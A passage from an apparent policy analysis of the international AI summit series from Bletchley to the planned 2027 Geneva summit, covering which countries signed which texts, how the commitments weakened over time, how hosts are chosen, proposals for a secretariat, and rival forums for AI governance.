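Totals can hide departures, since newcomers may replace governments that have lost interest. The next table follows the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, and the EU.

| Bletchley signatories | Seoul, leaders | Seoul, ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea; also the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
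| Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Israel, Philippines, Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil, China, Ireland | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nigeria | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Türkiye | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Countries signing, out of 28** | **10** | **25** | **22** | **26** |

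The low figure for the Seoul leaders' declaration is misleading, because most of the countries that did not sign it signed the ministers' statement a day later. Excluding that declaration, 18 of the 28 countries have signed every text. Six original signatories did not sign in Paris, although press coverage focused on two of them. Five of the six signed in New Delhi. No country has had to apply for readmission after skipping a text, which is an advantage of opt-in texts.

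Countries outside this group have signed less consistently from one summit to the next. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, seven are missing from the New Delhi list: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. None has announced that it is withdrawing from the series. A country may be missing because it disagreed, because no minister traveled, or because nobody in the capital cleared the text in time.

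New Delhi was the most cohesive summit so far by the measure used here. It kept 26 of the original 28 countries, including both leading AI powers.

### How the promises changed

Cohesion and depth moved in opposite directions. The next table compares what governments wrote on four points. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement because it is the more detailed of the two.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
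|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest danger named | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that escapes oversight | Harm to "information integrity" | None |
| Testing | Developers should test for safety | Outside evaluations and common guidelines | Nothing, apart from "audit" in a list of projects | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Typical undertaking | "We resolve" | "We plan to" | "We recognize the need" | "We take note" |
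| Follow-up | Another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds before the next summit | Four other events in 2025 | No date or meeting |

The word "risk", alone or in compounds, occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi Declaration, which also lacks the word "safety". Word counts are a crude measure because governments can discuss dangers under other names, but the most similar passages in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations show the same trend. The signatories wrote at Bletchley that "deepening our understanding" of potential risks was "especially urgent", and in New Delhi that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" was still important.

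The wording also became more guarded. The New Delhi signatories "take note" of most of the summit's products, using the phrase six times. The phrase is standard in UN texts and means that a government acknowledges a document exists without endorsing it. The signatories also used "voluntary" ten times. The word does not appear in the Bletchley text, although that text was no more binding.

Depth on safety rose between Bletchley and Seoul, so the decline was not steady. Of all the summit texts, the Seoul plan for thresholds comes closest to a promise that someone could check, because it had a subject, partners and a deadline. Even there, ministers wrote only of an "ambition" to develop proposals "for consideration". The plan still stands out by the standard of Downs and colleagues, which compares a promise with what governments would have done anyway, because few of the 27 countries had been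 about to define dangerous levels of AI ability on their own. The deadline then passed without any such proposals in the Paris statement, and no leader faced visible consequences.

On subjects other than catastrophic risk, Paris arguably went further than earlier summits, because some governments founded a body and gave it work to do. Judging the whole series by catastrophic risk alone would miss this. However, no summit text contains a target, a penalty or a procedure for checking what signatories have done.

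Governments also became less specific about follow-up. The signatories at Bletchley looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the leaders in Seoul looked forward to meeting in France. In Paris, governments listed four other events at which they would follow up on their commitments, but not the next summit in India, although the French presidency announced that India would host one. In New Delhi, they looked forward only to "continued cooperation". Swiss plans for 2027 show that the series can continue without such provisions, but a host who wants to review earlier promises has no text to cite in support.

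### Why both powers signed in New Delhi

China's signature is easier to explain than America's. China had already signed at Bletchley and Paris, though not at Seoul. Those two summits had quite different agendas and, counting India as co-chair in Paris, three hosts. New Delhi also offered several things Beijing would like, including respect for "national sovereignty", favorable words about open-source AI, and wider access for developing countries.

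American support is harder to explain, since the United States had refused an apparently harmless statement in Paris only a year earlier, under the same president. The best-supported explanation is the wording. Nearly everything American officials reportedly disliked in Paris was missing from the New Delhi text. It did not mention diversity, gender equality, human rights, climate or the UN, and the words "inclusive", "sustainable" and "governance" did not appear. It still mentioned energy, but as a matter of efficiency. It referred instead to "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", language that could have come from an American speech.

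Governments had settled this wording before the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, differs from the final version only in small corrections and a blank space for the endorsers. Any concessions India made to bring in reluctant governments therefore came before their delegations arrived. The earlier drafts, which would show what each government asked for, are not public.

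A second explanation is that the United States had more reason to please India than France. Earlier that February, the United States and India had announced a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Indian goods, and refusing to sign would have embarrassed Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Vance had gone to Paris partly to criticize European regulation. But India had co-chaired the Paris summit, where Vance thanked Modi from the stage, and the United States still did not sign. Good relations with the host may have helped, but apparently they were not enough to get the United States to sign a text it disliked.

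The agenda's shift from safety to growth suited the Trump administration, but most of that shift had already happened in Paris, where the United States still refused to sign. Dropping catastrophic risk may have been necessary for an American signature, but it was clearly not enough.

The United States signed the declaration even though the leader of its delegation, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and centralized control would stand in the way of AI's benefits. Signing was consistent with this position because the declaration set up no global governance and its principles were voluntary, as CADE noted. Earlier the same month, the United States had declined in Spain to endorse the more specific REAIM text on military AI. The administration seems to be judging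 AI texts case by case, although the change of host could also explain the different decisions.

The British government that refused to sign the Paris text signed New Delhi's, although its stated objections applied more strongly to the New Delhi text, which left out global governance and barely mentioned national security. Ministers may have decided that staying out achieved nothing, or they may have wanted good relations with India. Britain has also signed exactly the same texts as the United States throughout the series. One shared refusal is weak evidence that Britain was following the United States, but the reasons it gave in 2025 cannot fully explain its refusal.

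This suggests reading the New Delhi list with some care. The host and the text changed together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects, but the evidence favors the text as the explanation, because it no longer included any request that the two powers disagreed about. The G20 did something similar in New Delhi in 2023, when it regained unanimity on Ukraine by dropping its statement of what most members thought.

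### A lost purpose or the price of a wider membership

Critics see the shift from "safety" to "action" to "impact" as a sign that the summits have lost their original purpose. CSIS described civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit as extremely disappointed by the one in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

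The critics' best evidence is the governments' own reasoning. At Bletchley, governments called for urgency because AI was changing at a fast and uncertain pace. That pace did not slow, and AI systems became far more capable over the later summits, so by the same reasoning governments should have been writing more about the risks by 2026.

Defenders of the wider agenda argue that the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, only three of them African, could not speak for the world about a technology that would affect everyone. Most governments have no company at the frontier of AI and little influence over those that do. They are more concerned with whether their schools, clinics and businesses will be able to use AI, and at what price. If a summit offers them nothing on these subjects, their leaders have little reason to come, and a future agreement on safety would lack their support. The defenders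 therefore consider a less substantive text acceptable in exchange for a forum that includes most of the world.

This is a good argument for adding subjects, but it does not explain why others disappeared. The Seoul ministers' statement covered safety, innovation and inclusivity, and included passages on biological weapons and AI that evades control. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed it. These governments did not insist on leaving out risks as a condition of taking part. Some of the countries that joined later might have, but there is no public record of it.

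The preferences of powerful governments explain the omissions better than the wider membership does. France wanted to present itself as a home for AI and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion at its summit, which would have fit poorly with warnings of catastrophe. By 2026, any host that wanted the United States to sign had to write a declaration acceptable to an administration hostile to regulation. The membership widened and the passages on safety weakened over the same two years, but the first need not have caused the second.

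The wider agenda could also have strengthened an agreement on safety if governments had traded access to AI for common safety rules. Signatories of the New Delhi Declaration recognized the importance of affordable access, but none promised to provide it, and the declaration did not make access conditional on accepting safety rules.

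## Hosts, secretariats and membership rules in the AI summit series

The signatories in New Delhi did not mention another summit in their declaration, but Switzerland had already offered to host one. The series continues because one government after another volunteers. Relying on volunteer hosts made the summits quick to start, and it helps explain why promises made at one summit rarely come up at the next.

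### How a government becomes the host

Albert Rösti, the Swiss communications minister, proposed a summit in Geneva while attending the Paris summit in February 2025. He had 2026 in mind but acknowledged that his government still had to discuss the idea, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. The 2026 summit went to India. By June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, had taken up the proposal, arguing that a summit would give the country a part in the international debate and strengthen its position in research.

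In January 2026 the Swiss government had the money to host the 2027 summit and had worked with India on the preparations, but it left the final decision to the summit in New Delhi, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The series has no set procedure for choosing a host. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin announced at a working session of leaders that Switzerland was ready to host. His announcement settled the matter. The United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028, has said that it will also co-host in 2027, but Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes that claim as unconfirmed.

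The host invites the guests, picks the theme and supplies the staff. It can move fast because it needs nobody's approval. Britain, for example, opened the Bletchley summit less than five months after announcing it. A leader who has publicly promised a summit also has a strong reason to make it succeed. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, observed that sherpas can use the leader's attention to win commitments from other governments. They added that high-level support for the series might owe much to the determination of particular leaders, such as those of Britain and France, and a later host may care less.

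Each host also has its own interests. Rösti told a Swiss business forum in September 2026 that the main goal in Geneva was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France used its summit in much the same way. A host courting investors has little reason to question companies in public about promises they made at another host's summit.

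Nobody else has the job of asking either. No office existed to find out why the Paris statement contained none of the proposals on thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted. Outside nonprofits do some of this work, but they cannot make a minister explain a missed deadline. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* recounts that the nonprofit, which brings together companies and researchers, spent the year after Paris studying how to check claims about AI systems and released its report in New Delhi.

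### Five choices about the design

Velasco and colleagues published their memo in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its thirty authors included Yoshua Bengio, Duncan Snidal, researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, and Henry de Zoete, who had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley. They wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI, which was not the main subject of any other forum, and set out five choices about how to run it.

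| Choice | Options | Examples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; regions taking turns; joint hosts | The G7 rotates by country, the G20 and the climate conferences by region; Britain and South Korea shared Seoul | Regions take turns, and countries within the region bid |
| Secretariat | The host's staff; a small core team that stays on; an independent office | G7 and G20 hosts; the OECD's support for the G20; the climate convention's secretariat | A small core team |
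| Participants | The host invites; fixed criteria; a core group with guests; all states | AI summits so far; the G7; the G20 and its guests; the climate conferences | A core group and a wider track |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; three hosts plan together; a steering committee | Bletchley; the G20; European Union presidencies; the Global Partnership on AI | Three hosts plan together |
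| Frequency | Yearly, with working groups; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | The first AI summits met about every six months; climate negotiators also meet each June | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

Under a fixed rotation, everyone knows years ahead who will host, but the turn may fall to a government that is unready or uninterested. Bidding tests whether a government wants to host, but it favors rich countries, and some governments will lose. Velasco and colleagues tried to combine the two methods by having the core group vote on bids two years in advance and prefer neutral places that the major AI powers would be willing to visit.

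Australia and Türkiye were deadlocked over who would host the 2026 climate conference until November 2025, when they agreed that Türkiye would host and Australia would lead the negotiations. The AI summits have avoided such an open contest. If several governments want to host in the same year, the current informal way of choosing hosts will be harder to defend, but a formal vote could give the United States and China something new to fight over.

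The choice of secretariat involves a similar compromise. The host's own staff are cheap and follow its wishes, but they may keep poor records and take their knowledge with them when they leave. An independent office would preserve more records and knowledge, but it would need money and an institution to house it, and governments may distrust that institution. The OECD already runs the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada started in 2018, but the OECD's members are mostly rich countries and do not include China.

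Governments normally found an organization by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as with climate. The AI summits began with the meetings and would have to add a secretariat afterward. Velasco and colleagues therefore recommended a small team that would stay for several summits, work beside the host's staff and grow only if necessary. Organizations with more than fifty permanent staff fared better in the survival statistics, so those statistics offer no evidence that such a small team would keep the series going. The team could still keep a list of what governments had promised.

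The memo models agenda-setting on the European Union, where three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month program. The AI summits would have a troika of hosts, and a steering committee from the core group would maintain a plan for several years. The G20 shows that a troika has limits, since the United States excluded South Africa in 2026 even though South Africa was in the troika as the previous host.

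Another weakness of the proposed agenda is that hosts would keep final authority over what their summit produces. Under the plan, France would have had to discuss dangerous thresholds in Paris but could still have left them out of the statement. Removing that authority might solve the problem, but fewer governments would then want to host.

The memo recommended a yearly summit with a smaller technical meeting in between. Governments need months to carry out a promise, and small ones cannot prepare a summit delegation twice a year, but AI systems can change considerably between annual meetings. In practice, the gaps between summits have grown each time, from six and a half months before Seoul to almost nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

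### A core group beside a wider summit

The memo's main proposal is to create two tracks with different participants. Track 1 would be a core group that deals with the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, experts or experience with regulation, and the leading AI companies would take part, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public, and the host would set its agenda. If governments wanted to negotiate a political declaration, they would concentrate on the core group.

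Velasco and colleagues suggested sixteen possible members of the core group: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All sixteen signed the Bletchley Declaration. None is in Africa or Latin America, so neither region could ever host a summit if only core members may do so. That rule would also have excluded Geneva, because Switzerland isn't on the list. Admitting more members or letting others host would solve these problems, but it would sacrifice some of the simplicity that was the group's purpose.

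The best argument for two tracks is that other subjects displaced severe risks in the Paris and New Delhi texts. With two tracks, a host could have its own program without displacing work on safety. Chatham House, a British think tank, considered the New Delhi summit too crowded, with too many agendas, to produce a meaningful agreement. It advised developing solutions in smaller settings and later using the large gatherings to spread them.

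Even if the European Union's seat counts for all 27 of its members, 156 of the 193 members of the United Nations would have no place in the smaller core group. They could join discussions of AI's benefits but not of its dangers, although an attack or an accident involving advanced AI could harm them too. The memo argues that these countries already have a voice in broader institutions, which the summits should not duplicate. It also recommends that the series take account of poorer countries' needs, but it gives them no vote on the core agenda.

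Inviting everyone does not guarantee influence either. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* that New Delhi recorded 600,000 participants, yet critics complained that companies had captured the event and that civil society groups were physically shut out. A farmers' organization or a small government may gain more influence from one meeting with the officials drafting the text than from attending a huge exhibition.

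A small core group would also bring together the governments that disagree most. Leaving aside the Seoul leaders' declaration, only three of the fifteen countries on the list have failed to sign a summit text, but those three are the United States, China and Britain. In New Delhi the head of the Chinese delegation, Chen Jiachang, supported deeper cooperation on global AI governance, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, while the head of the American delegation rejected global governance entirely. Reducing the number of participants from 88 to sixteen does not strengthen a consensus text if the most reluctant participant is still included.

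This is a serious objection to having the core group write declarations, but a weaker one to having it do other work, such as comparing safety test results or warning one another about a newly discovered danger. Members could do that work without agreeing on how the world should govern AI. Smaller groups of them could also make promises together, as governments did with the gift baskets at the nuclear summits.

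Velasco and colleagues conceded that no secretariat can replace political will, and wrote that keeping governments committed would matter more than any design. A permanent team could have reminded ministers in Paris about the thresholds but not made them adopt any. Too many rules might weaken commitment, because a leader who cannot shape a summit may not want to pay for it. Still, reminding ministers takes little effort, and having to drop a promise openly may embarrass a government more than letting everyone forget it.

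### What governments had adopted by 2026

Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the series had grown but still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They argued that this reliance limited the series' long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings alongside the summits.

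Of the 2025 memo's recommendations, governments have come closest to following the one on choosing hosts early. The memo recommended two years' notice, and by February 2026 it was publicly known that the Emirates would host in 2028. Switzerland, however, had only sixteen months to prepare after its confirmation, and neither host was chosen by a vote among bidders. Hosts also cooperate more than they used to. Switzerland prepared its offer with India, planned to work with the Emirates, and still called India a key partner that autumn, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). This cooperation is close to a troika, though it has no rules.

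Governments have not created a core group, a permanent team or a shared agenda for several years, and every listed measure that would bind a future host remains a proposal. The changes they have accepted give a host more time and help without reducing its control.

### The work between summits

Some work started at the summits continues from year to year. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley and is chaired by Bengio. It assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026), more than a hundred experts contributed, and an advisory panel included nominees from over thirty countries and international organizations, including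 the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

Britain, China and the European Union backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. The report was still published, because experts write it and no government has to approve every line. It can therefore keep covering a subject that governments have dropped from their own texts, though it cannot make them discuss it.

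The institutes that test AI models for governments have also kept working together. The network that leaders promised in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Velasco and colleagues listed its members as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's AI Office. They warned that China, which was not a member, might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network.

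In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, the American one becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States stayed in the network under a name its government could accept, though critics can reasonably see the new names as another retreat from safety. Developing common methods of measurement is technical work, which has tended to outlast political quarrels.

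The companies' promises in Seoul had a clearer deadline than anything the governments wrote. Sixteen companies promised to publish their risk frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, the month after the Paris summit. That is a fair result for a voluntary pledge, since several of the twelve had published no such framework before Seoul. But eight of the twenty had missed the deadline, apparently without penalty from the governments that had announced the pledge.

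Publishing a framework is also much easier than obeying it. Each company decides which risks are too great and whether its own model has reached that level, and the summits have no inspectors. The pledge may matter more for how other bodies have used it. According to Velasco and colleagues, European officials built on the summit commitments when they developed a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which carries fines.

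### Geneva in June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Safety is back among the host's stated aims after disappearing from the New Delhi text. However, this priority need not lead back to the Bletchley agenda, because a hospital can use a model safely even if the model's developer has no plan for keeping criminals from building weapons with it.

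The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the summit and recruit important participants. It estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence over the agenda or the political results. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in a series of consultations before the summit, called "Road to Geneva". *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026), from the industry group digitalswitzerland, presents a national action plan on AI as the main Swiss contribution. The group hopes the plan will help the country attract investment.

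Swiss officials have also linked the summit to the United Nations. Rösti announced the dates on 6 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which also met in Geneva. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Switzerland wanted to emphasize the participation of developing countries and bring rules closer to science and practical uses. The summit will take place alongside AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, so delegates from small countries can attend both on one trip, though they may find it harder to tell which meeting is responsible for what.

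Officials were aware of that danger in May 2026, when they discussed their plans with more than 65 people from civil society, business, research and government. They said they were looking for a way to institutionalize the series without duplicating existing forums, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Participants asked for a public register that gave each commitment a named owner and a deadline, for reviews between summits, and for some independent monitoring. Those from Asia asked whether Switzerland would follow up on what governments and companies had promised in India.

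A register of governments' promises would be a cheap way to give the summit series the record it lacks. Switzerland could publish one in its own name, as hosts do with chair's summaries, so no other government could veto it. The Emirates would then have to continue it, and a government might respond by making vaguer promises that are harder to list. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) also reports that contributors wanted practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. The Swiss parliamentarian Gerhard Andrey (2026) likewise argued in *Parldigi direkt* that the meeting must not end with just a nice group photo.

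The series looks fairly secure for the next two years. If the Emirates hold their summit in 2028, it will be the sixth, whereas the cyberspace conferences ran out of hosts after five. Swiss officials said in May that Japan was also interested in hosting a future summit. Governments evidently still think the prestige and the chance to attract investors are worth the effort of hosting. Hosts get these benefits whether or not anyone kept the promises made at earlier summits, so their willingness is good evidence that the series will last but almost no evidence that governments act on what they agree. The lengthening gaps between meetings are a small sign that the series may be weakening, and the rank of the people the United States and China send to Geneva will be a better indicator.

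## Rival forums for AI governance and the split between the United States and China

A government that dislikes what an AI summit produces can turn to other forums. The United Nations will hold a global meeting on AI in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. China runs a yearly conference and is setting up an international organization, the G7 has invited AI executives to lunch with its leaders, and American and Chinese officials have begun to talk directly.

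### Why overlap can drain a forum or protect it

When several forums cover the same subject, governments can work through the one that best suits their aims, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. For example, if three forums all deal with testing AI models, a government that wants strict tests might work through the first and a government that wants none through the second. Each can then cite its own forum's text when pressed to compromise in the third. The third forum can weaken even if no government leaves it, because officials and leaders give their time to the other two. The cyberspace conferences lost their subject to UN groups in roughly this way.

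The line model used earlier for the strength of a text shows how alternatives can prevent an agreement. Suppose two governments prefer texts at 3 and 8. If the alternative is no text, the first accepts anything up to 6 and the second accepts anything on the scale, so they can agree. Now suppose the first government has its own forum that would adopt a text at 2, the second has one that would adopt a text at 7, and a government can follow only one set of rules. The first will then accept only texts between 2 and 4, and the second only texts between 7 and 9, so no text suits both. If the forums' texts are compatible, however, a government can sign both, and having overlapping forums does little harm.

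Robert Keohane and David Victor made the case for overlapping institutions in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely connected set of institutions that deal with parts of the same subject, with no single body in charge. They argued that governments' interests in the climate differed too much for one comprehensive agreement. In a looser arrangement, different groups could work on different parts of the problem and change course as they learned more. The complex they described included the Montreal Protocol. The chemicals it phased out also warm the planet, so it slowed warming even when the main climate talks were stalled. They did not think every regime complex works well, and judged them partly by whether their parts reinforce or undercut one another.

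### A study of 534 organizations

Reinsberg's *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* tests whether overlap shortens or lengthens the lives of formal organizations. Of the 534 organizations in the data, founded between 1815 and 2014, 395 (74 percent) survived to 2014.

Reinsberg recorded which of nine issue areas each organization covered and which of eight tasks it performed, such as setting standards or monitoring. The overlap between two organizations is the similarity of their issue areas multiplied by the similarity of their tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if one body works on security and technology and another on technology and development, they share one of two areas, so their issue similarity is 0.5. If they each perform three tasks and share two, their task similarity is about 0.67, and their overlap is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.33.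 When the lists differ in length, the number of shared entries is divided by the square root of the product of the two lengths. An organization's score is its average overlap with all the others.

Organizations founded among others that did similar work were more likely to last. The estimated chance of survival was 57.5 percent for organizations whose work was least similar to that of others at founding, and 89.7 percent for those whose work was most similar. The margins of error are wide (41 to 74 percent and 81 to 99 percent) but do not overlap. An analysis that followed organizations year by year gave the same general result.

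The effect appeared only when the overlapping organizations had members in common. If secretariats were keeping one another alive by sharing information and projects, overlap should also have helped organizations without common members. The effect was also limited to organizations whose surroundings included many of the nine most powerful states, which Reinsberg took to be the G7 countries, China and Russia. Reinsberg concludes that powerful governments maintain several similar organizations so that they can choose between them. Forum shopping may therefore preserve a forum rather than threaten its survival.

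Reinsberg acknowledges that this is a correlation. Governments probably create more organizations for subjects they care about, and might have kept them going anyway. In a smaller sample of 43 regional organizations, 35 had at some point been what Julia Gray called "zombies". Overlap was associated with more zombies where weaker states were in control and fewer where powerful states were.

The AI summits are too informal to appear in this study, but several other forums address the same subject and include their most powerful participants. If the finding applies to the summits, having many rivals should make them more durable, but the finding gives no reason to expect more cohesion or depth.

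### The main venues at the end of 2026

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes five meetings on AI that governments held in Evian, Geneva and Shanghai over about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Small foreign ministries would have struggled to follow so many meetings. The table compares the main forums, including Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

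| Forum | Participants | Sponsor | How it decides | Main output by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 89 countries signed in New Delhi | Each summit's host | Opt-in declarations | Five joint texts |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | UN General Assembly | Discussion; the Assembly sets the mandate | First session, July 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | UN General Assembly | Experts write the reports | First report, without policy recommendations |
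| World AI Conference | More than 1,400 guests announced for 2026 | China | China sets the program | An action plan and a collection of AI uses |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | China | Governments join by signing an agreement | The founding agreement |
| G7 at Evian | Seven countries and the EU, with five partner countries | France, as host | Consensus | A text on children's safety online |
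| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | US State Department | Opt-in declaration | Plans and funding for secure supply chains |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Both | Both must agree | A planned dialogue and incident channel |

### The United Nations: everyone attends

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel together in August 2025, without a vote. Both followed from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that governments had adopted a year earlier. But the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two. China voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Majority voting let the UN appoint the panel over American objections, which a consensus forum could not have done, but the UN can't make the United States use the panel's findings.

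The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking supports the argument that many of them attend AI meetings mainly for access to the technology, though it does not show that they oppose work on safety.

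The Trump administration did attend, though its delegation was modest for a meeting of every UN member. Katie Strickland, a senior White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years. The dialogue, the UN's main political forum on AI, is therefore less secure than the summit series, which already has hosts for 2027 and 2028.

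The panel may prove more useful than the dialogue. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence.

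The two scientific reports cover many of the same risks, including biological threats and disruption to jobs. Some of this is duplication, but it is useful because the UN panel could still publish on these risks if another sponsor withdrew its backing from the safety report, as the United States did in 2026. Keohane and Victor hoped for this kind of overlap.

### China's conference and its new organization

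China has held its World AI Conference in Shanghai since 2018. It is largely a trade fair, with more than 300 new products announced for the 2026 edition, but Chinese leaders also use it for diplomacy. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which will probably be headquartered in Shanghai.

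That is about a third as many countries as signed the New Delhi Declaration. The signatories include no Western country and few African ones. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July discussion held by Brookings, an American think tank, said the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had helped other countries more by releasing AI models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

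The organization, based in Shanghai, could still outlast the AI summits. It has a founding agreement, and if it also gets a large permanent staff, it will have a feature strongly associated with survival among formal organizations. China has good reason to keep funding a body it founded. But the United States has not joined, so the organization's survival alone would not make it a forum where the two countries reach agreement.

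### Evian and access to American models

At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure over a working lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French developer Mistral. The leaders' only substantial text on AI concerned children, calling for age-appropriate systems and joint action against AI-generated abuse material. They did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process, through which companies report how they manage AI risks, although ministers had updated its reporting framework in May.

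A more pressing concern for America's partners that summer was trusted access, or whether they could count on being allowed to use the strongest American models. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The administration then held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Cameron Kerry, one of the Brookings authors, described on 1 July as an embargo that damaged hopes of exporting American AI. Participants in the July discussion said many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

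Anthropic's later model Fable 5.2 is now public, but the episode showed allies that an American decision could delay technology they planned to rely on. It also made Chinese models more attractive as a backup. Pax Silica gained ten signatories at its June meeting, bringing the total to 24, and 34 countries joined the United States in a separate statement favoring AI-driven growth. Interest is strong, but those governments may have signed partly because they feared being left out, which is a weaker basis for a lasting forum than agreement on its aims.

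### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

The Biden administration held only one formal meeting on AI with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026). In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow reports that former American officials supported the talks because they would show Washington more of China's advances, risks and weaknesses.

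In New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. This kept the hardest dispute out of the talks, but it also excluded the concession China probably wants most. China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

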